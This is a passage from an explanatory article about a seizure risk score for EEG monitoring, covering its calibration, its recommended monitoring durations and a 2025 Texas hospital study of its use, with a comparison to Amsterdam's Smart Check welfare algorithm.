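| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Patients who had seizures | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The predictions were somewhat too low for most scores, but the overall calibration error was only 4.0%, and the AUC was still 0.804. The researchers also calculated the score from the first hour of recording. Based on that score, they advised stopping after that hour for patients with no points, after 12 hours for those with one, and after at least 24 hours for the rest. Following this advice would miss seizures in 3–4% of patients in each group.

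Smart Check was also interpretable, so interpretability alone cannot explain why the seizure score performed better. Doctors can see a seizure on an EEG and describe the warning signs in standard terms, whereas welfare staff had to judge what was worth investigating. Researchers also tested the score at new hospitals before recommending how to use it. They did not examine its errors by ethnicity or parenthood, as journalists did by citizenship and parenthood in Amsterdam.

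A hospital system in Texas added the score to its EEG reports in January 2025. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitoring of patients with at most two points became 22.5% shorter. That figure matches the fall from an average of 28 hours in December to 21.7 in February. Across all such patients before and after the change, the average fell by about 15%, from 26.6 to 22.6 hours. Doctors followed the advice only partly, monitoring patients with no points for 16.4 hours on average although the recommendation was one hour.

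None of the 101 patients with at most two points had a seizure during monitoring, although about 17 would be expected to based on the published risks. The patients may have differed from those in earlier studies, or the doctors may have scored them differently. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the reduction in monitoring.
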